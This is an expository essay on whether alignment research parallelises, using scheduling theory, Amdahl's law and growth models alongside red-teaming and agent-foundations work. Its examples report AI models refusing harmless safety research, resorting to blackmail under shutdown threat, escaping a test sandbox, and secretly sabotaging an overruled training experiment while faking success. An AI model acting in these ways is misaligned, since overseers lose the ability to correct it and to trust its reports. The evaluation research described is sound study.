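# Alignment research that can be divided among many people and research that must be done in sequence

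## Two kinds of alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether a given system does. Part of the field deals with faults in products already on sale, such as a chatbot that flatters people or reports a job as done when it isn't. The larger worry is about systems nobody has built yet. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can. Superintelligence means a system far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. Both terms are loose, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, point out that people dispute what counts as superintelligence and how much risk a misaligned one would pose.

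The fear is that a superintelligent system with goals its makers did not intend would act on those goals, and that nobody could then regain control. Developers can't safely test for this directly, because they would have to put a possibly hostile superintelligence where it could do serious harm. Researchers instead test weaker models, inspect the computations inside models, and work on theory.

An agenda is a line of research with its own central problem and methods, and some idea of what progress would look like. Red-teaming and agent foundations are two agendas that differ sharply in what they can do with extra people. A red-teaming group with ten times the staff would do roughly ten times the testing in the same month, but it is much less clear how the same increase would affect agent foundations.

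Work is decomposable, or divisible, when people can do its parts at the same time and combine them afterwards with little effort. Work is serial when its steps must be done in order, so adding people does not shorten it. Most projects contain some of each, and the proportions are easier to judge by looking at the daily work.

### A week of red-teaming

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, lists 34 papers on evaluations of capabilities, 13 on how well models act on their own over long tasks, and 11 on whether models understand their own situation. Red-teaming is a kind of evaluation in which the tester tries to make the system misbehave, in order to find weaknesses before somebody else does.

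The UK government's AI Security Institute has a team that tests AI models for alignment. Its job advertisement, *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026), describes the work as building evaluations, running them on models before release, and reporting the results to developers and governments. In one round of testing, the team found that Anthropic's Claude models sometimes refused to help with harmless safety research. Anthropic then tested for the fault and fixed it in its next release.

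Suppose that on Monday a developer gives a team a nearly finished model to test. The team starts with a hypothesis, for example that the model will use blackmail if someone threatens to change its goals. One person writes a scenario in which the model manages email at an invented company and finds a compromising message. Another builds the fake emails, documents and software tools. The team runs the model through the scenario many times, reads the transcripts, tallies the results, and then uses them to improve the scenario.

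Software now does much of the work in the middle of that list. Anthropic released a free tool called Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), in which one AI model simulates the users and tools, a second is the model being tested, and a third scores the transcript. The researcher writes short instructions in plain English, and Petri works on all of them at once. An initial demonstration tested 14 models on 111 instructions, and none of the 1,554 pairings had to wait for another. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

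The scale at a large developer is greater still. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports about 4,100 test sessions for each model under study. The sessions were drawn from a largely handwritten list of about 2,100 scenarios, and a judge model scored each session on several dozen traits. Experts also read hundreds of transcripts and spent many person-days on the whole assessment. Writing the scenarios is among the easiest research tasks to divide, since ten people could write 210 each and hardly speak until they compared lists for duplicates.

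Running many test sessions matters here because bad behaviour can be rare. In one set of tests, Anthropic had an automated attacker plant hidden instructions in material that Fable 5.1 would see while operating a computer. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and two of the 2,800 succeeded. In one of thousands of trials, an outside tester caught the same model exploiting a flaw in its sealed-off test environment to read files it should not have reached. A small team working by hand would probably have missed both problems. But Anthropic concedes that some behaviours are too rare to measure reliably with any feasible number of sessions.

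Some of the week's work is hard to divide for another reason. Someone has to decide which behaviours to look for, and at the end someone has to judge what 4,100 scored sessions imply about a model that will soon be used in situations the scenarios never covered. That final judgement can't be split among ten people the way the tests can. Bowkis and colleagues count it among the hardest steps in the field, because the pieces of evidence share assumptions and so can all be wrong together.

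### A week of theory

Agent foundations is theoretical research on what agents, goals and optimisation are. Its practitioners hope that later methods for making AI safe can build on it, much as engineering builds on Newton's mechanics. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes spending the working day reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking hard, and trying to state and prove theorems. Altair also searches for earlier papers and talks ideas over with other researchers, but has never felt that the next step should be an experiment.

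In an earlier piece, *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), Altair describes working without an adviser or teammates and staying on one kind of activity for a few days at a time. Whole weeks can go into learning new mathematics and talking to colleagues, and others into the research problems and writing up.

A theorist doing the second kind of research might spend a week trying to define what it means for a system to have a goal. A natural place to start is optimisation, which Altair describes informally as a system's state being steered into a smaller region of the states it could be in. As a first attempt at a definition, the theorist might say that a system optimises if the set B of states in which it ends up is much smaller than the set A of states in which it could start.

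It can be tried on Altair's list of examples, which includes a ball rolling down a hill, a cap that keeps water in a bottle, a gas at an even temperature, biological evolution, human beings and the entire universe. The ball can start anywhere on the slope (A) and comes to rest at the bottom (B), so it passes. The bottle cap arguably passes too, since without it the water could spill onto the floor, but hardly anyone would say that a bottle cap wants something.

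So the theorist adds a condition, perhaps that the system must still reach B after someone knocks it off course. The ball still qualifies, because it rolls back down. Requiring the system to get round obstacles as well may exclude the ball, since a wall stops it but a person can walk round the wall. The theorist then has to check that evolution, which presumably should qualify, still does, and recheck every other example on the list. By the end of the week, the theorist may have a better definition, or only a clearer idea of why the old one failed.

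A colleague could work on the bottle cap while the theorist works on evolution, which would help a little. But nobody can prove theorems about a definition that doesn't exist yet, and each new version of the definition depends on what went wrong with the last. The pace is slow even by academic standards. Altair expected incremental progress, with something fit to write up as a paper by the end of the third year and a substantial body of results, possibly negative ones, by the end of the sixth.

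Altair defends spending so much time away from experiments by arguing that powerful agents don't exist to experiment on, that current AI models do not show the phenomenon in question, and that the field lacks understanding of facts it already has. In a long reply under the essay, a critic disagrees, pointing out that humans exist, as do cheap AI models that are somewhat intelligent and somewhat agentic, and arguing that a theory of agency that explains nothing about either deserves little trust. If the critic is right, the theorist has been leaving out a part of the work that other people could do at the same time.

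Alignment research also differs in how people judge its quality. Empirical alignment work is research judged mainly by experiments on AI systems. Conceptual alignment work is research that neither experiment nor formal proof can settle, so people judge it mainly by thinking it through. This distinction follows the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which groups conceptual work with philosophy and futurism, fields where people have a weak record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith groups mathematics with ordinary science because mathematicians have reliable ways to check a proof. Agent foundations falls partly in each group, since anyone competent can check a theorem about B and A, but whether B and A have anything to do with goals is a conceptual question.

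Whether alignment research is empirical or conceptual doesn't determine whether it can be divided among many people. A chain of experiments in which each design depends on the last result is empirical, but it must be done in sequence. Fifty people who each think up a different way for AI to go wrong are doing conceptual work in parallel. Most empirical work may well be divisible and most conceptual work serial, but that claim needs evidence.

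### Where the contrast came from

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked whether faster economic growth was good for humanity's chances with AI. Growth pays for more researchers and computers, both for safety work and for capabilities work, the research that makes AI more powerful. If both kinds of work sped up equally, they would finish sooner but in the same order. Yudkowsky thought capabilities work would speed up more. Safe AI seemed to him more mathematical and more dependent on insight, while builders of unsafe AI could combine many separate pieces and rely on raw computing power. Safety work would therefore be harder to divide among many people, and slower growth would be good news. He presented this as his impression, without data.

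MIRI was then nearly the whole field, but that had changed by 2021. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, adamShimi (2021) judged that applied work, meaning experiments and the adaptation of existing machine learning, had dwarfed conceptual work in people, publications and prestige, and insisted that the field needed both. By then MIRI had put much of its time into other problems. Replying to adamShimi, Rob Bensinger of MIRI said he thought the main reason was that powerful AI looked closer than before, and there might not be enough time to finish the core of agent foundations.

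In 2022 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, turned that shortage of time into a general argument. Researchers at AI companies had defended their capabilities work on the ground that it advanced alignment even more. Soares replied that they were counting person-years of labour, which a rich and frightened world could buy in large numbers at short notice. He used a small numerical model to argue that the scarce resource was calendar time, which he called serial time. A project that must go through several slow steps in order will fail, he argued, if the deadline moves up, however much parallel work the world got in exchange.

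Yudkowsky had contrasted safety with capabilities, whereas Soares drew a distinction within alignment research. As a rule of thumb, he considered observing how current systems behave easier to divide among many people and work that needs new theoretical concepts more serial, with much of the field somewhere in between. His argument that conceptual work must be done in sequence relies largely on the history of mathematics and physics.

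### Why it matters in December 2026

When Soares wrote, adding labour meant adding people, and the people who can do this research are few and take years to train. Now AI agents can supply labour too. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could also do alignment research.

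An agent that can carry out a kind of task does not necessarily succeed at it most of the time. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figure that agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, and that they fail 75% of complex coding tasks in one area. For divisible work, a success rate near one half can be enough. If each attempt at a task had an independent 46% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success about 84% of the time. Real failures cluster on the same hard tasks, so the true gain is smaller, and repeated attempts help only where someone can easily tell a good result from a bad one. Where that is possible, spending more on computing directly produces more research. According to Udinmwen, some researchers run up computing bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents.

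AI agents already do some alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that the best methods from AI agents beat those of 28 experienced researchers at reducing faults that public benchmarks can measure. No comparable result exists for a theorist's work, which has no benchmark.

March 2028 is fifteen months away, and a theorist who began today and kept to Altair's schedule would not have a first paper by then. Carlsmith fears a period in which AI labour speeds up capabilities research while safety research still depends on humans, who are slow and scarce, and concludes that AI must do alignment research as well. But if part of that research must be done in sequence, a million extra agents would speed up only the part that can be divided, unless they can also complete each step faster than a person does.

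This distinction raises several questions. Which alignment work can be divided among many people, and must conceptual work be done in sequence, or is it just usually done that way? Do funders, AI companies and plans for automated research favour work that can be divided? If so, is that a mistake, or a sensible way to get the progress that money can buy in the time available?

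## How much extra researchers can shorten a project

Engineers who built computers with many processors found that the extra processors sped up some jobs greatly and others hardly at all. Two numbers explain most of the difference, and they apply equally to a research project. Total work, W, is the labour the project needs, in person-years. The longest chain, S, is the time in calendar years taken by the longest sequence of steps in which each must wait for the one before. *The Work-Span Cost Model* (Westrick, 2025), a set of lecture notes from New York University, calls them work and span.

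Suppose a small evaluation project needs one person to spend a month designing the tests, twelve person-months to run them, and one person to spend a month judging the results. One person would need 14 months to do all of it. If the testing can be split into twelve one-month pieces, twelve people could finish the project in three months, with one month each for design, testing and judgement. A thousand people would also need three months, because the stages must be done in order and each takes at least a month.

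Now let p people work on any project, and call the time they take T. In a year they supply at most p person-years of labour, so T can't be less than W/p. It can't be less than S either, because each step on the longest chain has to wait its turn however many people are standing by. So:

T ≥ the larger of W/p and S

One person working alone takes W years, and no team can finish in less than S years, so a team can be at most W/S times as fast as one person. For the evaluation project, that limit is 14/3, a little under five.

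That is the best a team could hope for. Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, worked out how far short a team can fall if it follows one simple rule, that nobody sits idle while some task is ready to start. Look at the task that finishes last, and go back to the latest moment before it began when somebody was idle. That person would have started the task if it had been ready, so another task that it depends on must still have been under way. Repeat the argument from that earlier task, and so on back to the beginning. This traces out a chain of tasks, one of which was under way whenever anyone was idle. The idle periods therefore add up to no more than S, with at most p − 1 people idle at once. The team's whole time, p × T, is the work plus the idleness, or at most W + (p − 1)S. Dividing by p gives:

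T ≤ W/p + (1 − 1/p)S

Brent proved the same bound in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974) by sorting a computation into stages. Since neither W/p nor S can exceed the best possible time, a team that simply keeps busy takes less than twice as long as a perfectly planned one. Four people on the evaluation project would take five months. They couldn't finish in under 3.5, and the bound guarantees that they finish within 5.75.

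### Soares's thousand person-years

Soares's argument about serial time is based on a model of this kind. He supposed that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 are divided into 180 pieces that each take one person five years and can all be done at the same time. The other 100 are divided into four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them. W is 1,000 person-years, S is 25 years, and W/S is 40.

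Forty people are enough to reach that limit. Four of them take one long piece each, and the other 36 each do five short pieces in a row. Over 25 years, those 36 people supply exactly the 900 person-years that the short pieces need, and all 40 people finish at the same time.

| People | Years needed (best schedule) | Speed-up over one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 20 | 50 | 20 |
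| 40 | 25 | 40 |
| 4,000 | 25 | 40 |

In a team of 4,000, only 184 people would have anything to do on the first day. After five years all the short pieces would be done, and only the four people on the long pieces would still have work, which would take them another 20 years.

Soares used the model to judge a tradeoff. In his example, AGI is 26 years away, and some line of research would immediately complete all 900 person-years of short work but bring AGI two years closer. This would finish nine tenths of the labour, but it would leave only 24 years for the long pieces, which need 25 years however many people work on them.

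These results depend on the 25-year figure, which Soares made up for illustration (he thought it rather fast for the kind of conceptual rebuilding he had in mind). If the long pieces also split into five-year ones, 200 people could finish the whole project in five years. If instead the four long pieces had to follow one another, S would be 100 years and ten people would be as quick as any larger team. The arithmetic can't show whether conceptual research really contains a long chain.

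The order of work matters too. Suppose the forty people start with the short pieces, perhaps because these give results sooner. By year 20 they have finished 160 of them. Twenty people then take the last 20 short pieces, four others start on the long ones, and the project ends in year 45. This order delays the project by 20 years, even though nobody broke Graham's rule.

Adding a worker can even delay a project whose jobs are badly ordered. Suppose a team has a fixed list of nine jobs, and each person who becomes free takes the first job on the list that is ready to start. The first four jobs are a three-month pilot study, then three two-month jobs. The next four take four months each and need the result of the last two-month job. The final job is a nine-month study that needs the pilot.

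Three people finish in 12 months, because no other job is waiting when one of them completes the pilot in month three, so that person starts the nine-month study immediately. With a fourth person, the team does all the two-month jobs at once. The four-month jobs are then ready early and come first on the list, so the long study doesn't start until month six and the project takes 15 months. Moving the study to the top of the list brings the time back to 12. Graham proved that adding people can never as much as double the time, and that the list can always be reordered so that the larger team finishes at least as quickly as the smaller one.

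### Amdahl's law

The best-known version of the argument comes from Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. Amdahl (1967) reported that about 40% of the instructions computers carried out were for managing data, and that this work seemed to be inherently sequential. A special-purpose machine might halve that share, but he thought it highly unlikely that anyone could reduce it by two-thirds. Parallel hardware would therefore run such jobs at most five to seven times as fast as a sequential machine.

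Amdahl's paper has no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the formula that now goes by that name. If a fraction f of the work is serial and the rest divides perfectly among p workers, then:

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/p)

As p grows, the speed-up approaches 1/f. A serial fraction of 20% gives a limit of five, and one of about 14% gives seven.

The correct f for this formula is S/W, which is 2.5% in Soares's model and gives a limit of 40. It is easy to use f = 0.1 by mistake, because the long pieces make up a tenth of the labour. That gives a limit of ten, which is too low because the four long pieces can be done at the same time. Even with the correct f, the formula overestimates how long a team of forty would take. It gives 49 years instead of 25 because it assumes that everyone else waits during the serial part, while in Soares's model the other 36 people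 have plenty to do.

Gustafson had a different complaint, that Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed problem size. His group at Sandia National Laboratories had a machine with 1,024 processors and three physics simulations whose serial share was between 0.4% and 0.8%. For those shares, Amdahl's formula allows a speed-up of about 110 to 200, but the group reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021. It got them by letting the problem grow with the machine, since people who get a bigger computer usually run a more detailed simulation and wait about as long as before. The serial part (loading the program, for example) hardly grows, so its share shrinks. If f is instead the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, the speed-up with p processors is f + (1 − f)p, which grows without limit as processors are added.

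Gustafson's formula describes red-teaming well, since a larger group tests more scenarios. But if the field has to answer one particular question before somebody builds AGI, the problem stays the same size however many people work on it, so Amdahl's limit holds.

### Why a step has to wait

What could shorten S depends on what takes up that time. A step may need the result of an earlier one, a problem may have to be worked out in one person's head, or an experiment may take a long time to run.

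The clearest case is work that needs an earlier result, as with the theorist who can't prove theorems without first having a definition. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) argue that some computational problems are also "inherently serial", such as mathematical reasoning and physical simulation. For example, a program simulating colliding balls must compute their current positions before it can compute their next ones.

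Extra workers can sometimes save time by starting the next step before the result it depends on is known. If the result will be either yes or no, one team can prepare the next step for yes and another for no, and the project discards half the work. But the number of teams needed doubles with each additional step prepared in advance. Twenty yes-or-no steps would take about a million teams, and research questions usually have far more than two possible answers.

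Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, considers an extreme case in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Trammell asks why a laboratory with enough chips couldn't try every possible AI model at once and keep the best. A model with ten trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, has at least 2 to the power of ten trillion possible settings. Just storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

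Some problems need to be kept in one mind even though their parts may not logically depend on each other. One person has to see all the parts together, and explaining a half-formed idea to a colleague can take longer than working it out alone. Soares's examples are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he doubts anyone could have produced without going away for several years to rework the concepts. This obstacle depends on who is doing the work. Trammell notes that copies of an AI model can start with the same knowledge and working notes, without years of education.

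An experiment's training run includes computations that can't start until earlier ones finish. More chips let a laboratory do more runs at once, but each run gets shorter only if the technology improves, for instance with faster chips.

Suppose a researcher, perhaps an AI, thinks ten times as fast as a person. Work that has to stay in one mind is all thinking, so it takes a tenth of the time. A step that depends on an earlier result still has to wait for it, but the wait is a tenth as long if that result also comes from thinking. An experiment takes as long to run as before.

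If one of Soares's 25-year pieces were pure thought, the fast thinker would finish it in two and a half years. If it contained 20 years of thought and five years of waiting for experiments, the fast thinker would need seven years, and even faster thinking could never bring that below five. If every piece were pure thought, forty fast thinkers would finish the whole project in two and a half years, while 4,000 ordinary researchers would still need 25. Amdahl similarly argued that effort on parallel processing in computers is wasted unless sequential speed rises by nearly as much.

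### The economists' exponent

Economists who study innovation don't list tasks at all. They relate the overall pace of progress to the number of researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a standard form of the equation:

rate of progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

R is research effort, A is the current level of technology and δ is a constant. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. The exponent λ (lambda), which lies between zero and one, determines how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the pace and a hundred times as many to raise it tenfold.

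Economists call the loss from duplicated research "stepping on toes". Building an identical second factory doubles the output of goods, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work benefits hardly anyone. According to Trammell, extra research effort helps only to the extent that people can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

The exponent can be used without knowing what the tasks are, but it doesn't show whether a project has room for more people. In Soares's model, λ is effectively 1 for teams of up to forty and zero for every researcher after that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests, in a note crediting Trammell, that a growing population of AI researchers could take the most divisible tasks first, leaving tasks that are progressively harder to divide. In that case λ would fall as the population grew, and a value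 measured on human research would be too high for a million AI agents.

A fixed λ above zero also implies that enough people can finish any project by any date. Suppose forty people need 25 years for a project, λ is 0.5, and ideas don't get harder to find. Finishing in a month would require working 300 times as fast, which takes 90,000 times as many people, or 3.6 million. Attempting this would be absurd, and it would fail if the project contained a 25-year chain of sequential steps, but the equation implies that it would work.

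### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell's main objection to the standard models is that, although they allow for diminishing returns, they still let progress go as fast as anyone likes if the research effort is large enough. He asks the reader to imagine engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers there are, they won't double it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds.

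A project can therefore use only so much research effort at any given time, though that limit can rise. A good enough simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once, and better robots might let them rebuild the line faster. Trammell calls whatever helps to divide, coordinate and recombine research "parallelization technology", and counts Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents as an example. In his model, useful research effort equals either the effort available or the effort that current parallelization technology can put to use, whichever is smaller.

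Once AI systems do the research themselves, progress depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the ceiling never limits progress and the standard equation holds. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than technology in general, progress accelerates without limit but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate won't keep rising.

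Trammell doesn't claim to know which of these will happen. He thinks that in the past researchers were usually scarcer than ways to use them. If so, most of the historical record comes from below the ceiling and is a poor guide to where the ceiling is. He expects a large one-time jump when machines take over from human researchers, because machines are easier to coordinate. But copies of one model share the same biases, and he suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

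He also proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed period. The problem could be making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. At some group size, additional agents would mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Researchers could then improve the agents' coordination tools and see whether that size increased.

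As Trammell recognises, a group that gets further also runs into harder problems, which is hard to tell apart from wasted effort. One control would be to compare ten agents working for a week with one agent working for ten weeks. The total labour is the same, so any gap would mostly reflect how much is lost by working in parallel. This experiment needs a problem with a score, so it could find the ceiling for NanoGPT but not for agent foundations.

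### What the models take for granted

Graham's machine starts with a complete list of tasks, the time each one takes, and which must come before which. Soares's model also includes this information. Researchers rarely have all of it when they start a project. A theorist who is still revising a definition, for example, can't list next month's tasks.

If nobody knows which tasks are needed, people will spend time on some that turn out not to matter. Soares briefly allowed for this by imagining, as a more realistic version of his 900 person-years, 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. That would yield 900 person-years of useful work from 18,000 paid ones. Uncertainty also makes extra people useful on the serial part. If ten researchers each attempt the same 25-year piece in their own way, it is more likely that at least one will succeed,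 though none will succeed any sooner.

The models also assume that someone allocates researchers well. Graham's rule requires only that everybody be busy on some task that is ready, but it assumes that the project needs every task on the list. Alignment researchers disagree about which tasks belong on the list, and they may learn where to put people from work that divides easily. If a year of cheap experiments showed that one of two theories was hopeless, it could save somebody from working on that theory for 25 years. A model with a fixed list of tasks leaves out this benefit.

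The simplest of these models assume that working together takes no extra time or resources. Brent explicitly ignores the time that processors need to communicate. Amdahl did account for the overhead of sharing, and estimated that two processors with a common memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver 1.8 times the performance. Graham also assumes that processors are identical, whereas researchers differ.

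Tadepalli criticises the economists' standard equation on similar grounds, because it treats research effort as a single quantity. By that equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and models research as a set of tasks, some of which AI can't yet do. In that model, more AI labour eventually stops helping if the tasks left to humans limit overall progress, even when all the tasks can be done at the same time.

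The models also treat the dependencies as fixed, but a different plan for solving the same problem can have different dependencies. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven steps in a row, while adding them in pairs, then adding the pairs, and so on, takes three. Brent proved a much more general result for arithmetic expressions. An expression with 1,000 nested terms can seem to require 999 steps in a row, because each operation seems to need the one before. Rewriting the expression lets enough processors finish in about 40 steps, though it takes roughly ten times as many operations in total. A better plan can therefore shorten the chain by using extra labour, although even Brent's method can't get below about ten steps for an expression of that size.

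Liu and colleagues argue that for some problems no such rewriting works efficiently. Nobody has found a way to rewrite Soares's 25-year pieces or shown that it can't be done.

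## How well different alignment agendas divide

Calling research "empirical" or "conceptual" conflates three properties: whether the work can be divided, whether anyone can check the results, and whether it needs concepts that nobody has yet. These properties often go together. Benchmark tests are easy to divide among people, their scores are easy to check, and running them takes no new ideas, while work on a theory of agency has none of these advantages.

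But research that needs new concepts isn't always hard to check. General relativity needed new concepts and was largely one person's work, yet astronomers could check its predictions. Deciding whether a model is safe to release after 4,100 test sessions may need no new concepts, but the decision is still very hard to check.

When adamShimi split the field into conceptual and applied research in 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI didn't know where to put some of MIRI's own projects, which used software experiments to test ideas for building AI on entirely new foundations. Bensinger suggested two scales instead, one running from present-day AI to novel AI and the other from whiteboards to code. adamShimi replied that the experiments counted as applied research and that the original split was about methods and standards of evidence. Neither scheme shows how many people could usefully work on a project.

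### How people judge research

Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, people mainly check whether some exact measure improved. Much capabilities research works like this, and so does alignment research that tries to make a model flatter users less or cheat less often. In "normal science", people also ask whether an experiment was well designed, what its results mean and what they predict. One of Carlsmith's examples is the finding that language models became misaligned in other ways after researchers trained them to write insecure code. The third kind is conceptual research, as defined earlier.

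Research can move between these categories as new tests become possible. Early arguments about deceptive AI were conceptual, but researchers can now test some of them on real models.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, similarly distinguishes individual tasks by how crisp or fuzzy they are. As Bowkis and colleagues explain the distinction, a crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Examples are proving a theorem and writing code for an experiment. A fuzzy task, such as judging what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Most tasks fall between the two.

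Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if nobody can write down the rule. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the ether, a substance that supposedly carried light, and polling more of them would not have corrected the error.

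Leike wrote in April 2026 that most alignment research is not very crisp and that judging it takes research taste. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he adds that decisions based on taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's research time. That fraction measures total work, and if every round of experiments has to wait for one of these decisions, they can still account for much of the longest chain of steps that must be done in sequence.

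How well work divides depends partly on how easy it is to check, because somebody has to check the pieces before putting them together. If a thousand people each try a different way of training a model and a program scores the results, merging their work only requires keeping the best one. If a thousand people each write an essay on what scheming is, somebody has to read the essays. At an hour each, that would take one person 25 working weeks. Several people could share the reading, but they would then have to settle their disagreements.

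A result can also be easy to check but tell people little about what they most want to know. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a tradeoff between direct feedback and safe feedback. A company can test an AI system by letting it trade with pretend money, then trade with real money, and then try to raise the company's value by any legal means. Each test is more direct and riskier than the one before. Alignment researchers can't run the equivalent of the last test on a superintelligence, so they have to rely on safer, less direct tests.

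### Seven agendas compared

The entries below compare seven agendas in these respects. They are rough judgements based on how researchers describe the work, because nobody has measured how well any of the agendas divides.

| Agenda | Smallest independent piece | What must come first | Cost of merging | How people check results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and red-teaming | One run of one scenario | A behaviour to look for and a working scenario | Low for a count, high for a verdict on the model | A judge model scores transcripts and people read some of them |
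| Post-training against known failures | One dataset or change to training | A failure that researchers can reproduce | Moderate, because all the fixes go into one model | Repeat the tests and look for side effects |
| Interpretability | One behaviour, internal feature or tool | A choice of what to look for inside the model | Low if teams use the same units, otherwise high | Alter the model's internals, or try the tool where the answer is known |
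| Scalable oversight | One trial of one method | A method, and questions with known answers | Low for scores, high for judgements that share errors | Compare with the known answers |
| Mathematical alignment theory | One lemma or counterexample | Exact definitions | Very low | Mathematicians or a computer check the proof |
| Agent foundations | One example or theorem | A draft definition | High while definitions keep changing | Proofs for the theorems, argument for the definitions |
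| Clarifying concepts | One borderline case or objection | A draft account of the concept | High, because one account has to fit all the cases | Argument and intuition |

### Testing models and correcting known faults

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave AI models invented jobs in which they could do harm. In one scenario, the model is the main research agent on a project at an AI company, and the project's leader has overruled its objections to an experiment. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models, and another AI model sorted the 240 transcripts by whether the model had complied, refused, interfered openly or interfered in secret. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. One method was to replace a file with zeros so that the training job seemed to succeed without making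 the intended change.

All 240 runs could have taken place at the same time, but the team first had to find the scenario by repeatedly writing, running and revising simulations, especially against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Separate groups can search for scenarios in parallel. In *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic added 70 scenarios to its free testing tool, bringing the total to 181, and invited outsiders to contribute more. Two AI testers and three AI judges then produced 1,086 scores for each model.

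Results from separate runs are easy to add up, and more runs give a more precise answer. Ten of the 12 models never interfered in secret, but with only 20 runs each, their true rate could still be as high as 16%, according to the formula that Lynch and colleagues use for their margins of error. If 2,000 runs also showed no secret interference, that limit would fall to about 0.2%. A laboratory with enough computing power could do all 2,000 in one afternoon.

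More runs would not show whether a model behaves the same way in real use. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked that the situation might be a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, but these are too few runs to tell whether the suspicion mattered. Anthropic has tried to make such scenarios more realistic by rewriting them and adding a filter that sends back implausible moves by the AI tester. On Claude models, the two changes together cut remarks about being tested by a median of 47%. They also made the temptations less conspicuous, so some models missed them. Anthropic learned this by reading the new transcripts, and anyone who wants to fix the problem has to start with those transcripts.

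Merging takes a lot of work when somebody has to turn many results into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a model isn't scheming. Suppose each would wrongly clear a scheming model 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, all ten would be wrong about six times in a million. Suppose instead that they all rely on one theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance this theory is wrong in a way that would make every paper clear the model. The chance that all ten are wrong is then at least 10%, and ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

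Post-training is the further training that turns a raw language model into a finished product. Researchers must be able to reproduce a fault before they can correct it at this stage, so the work usually follows an evaluation. In 2025, models from several companies resorted to blackmail in tests where someone was about to shut them down. According to Leike, Anthropic reduced this family of faults to essentially zero in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with some additional training data, and one colleague did most of the work. Anthropic also reduced the rate to zero with a small set of chats in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma. This surprised the company because the tests involve an agent that uses tools, while the chats involve none. A laboratory could try dozens of such datasets at once and use the tests to rank them.

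The fixes then have to work together in one model. While developing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that one of its datasets made the model much more aware of being tested, and removed that dataset. People who prepare datasets separately may not see effects like this until somebody trains a model on the whole mixture. A score of zero also covers only the faults that people already know how to test for. In the sabotage scenario of summer 2026, a later Claude model, Opus 4.8, interfered without permission in five of 20 runs, though it told the team each time.

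### Looking inside models and supervising their work

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model does from the computations inside it. In a 2025 example that Carlsmith cites, researchers traced how a model worked backwards to give a false answer with misleading reasoning. They then altered the internal features involved to test whether these caused the behaviour. Another team with the same tools could trace a different behaviour at the same time. Combining many such explanations into an account of the whole model is much harder, because they all have to use the same terms.

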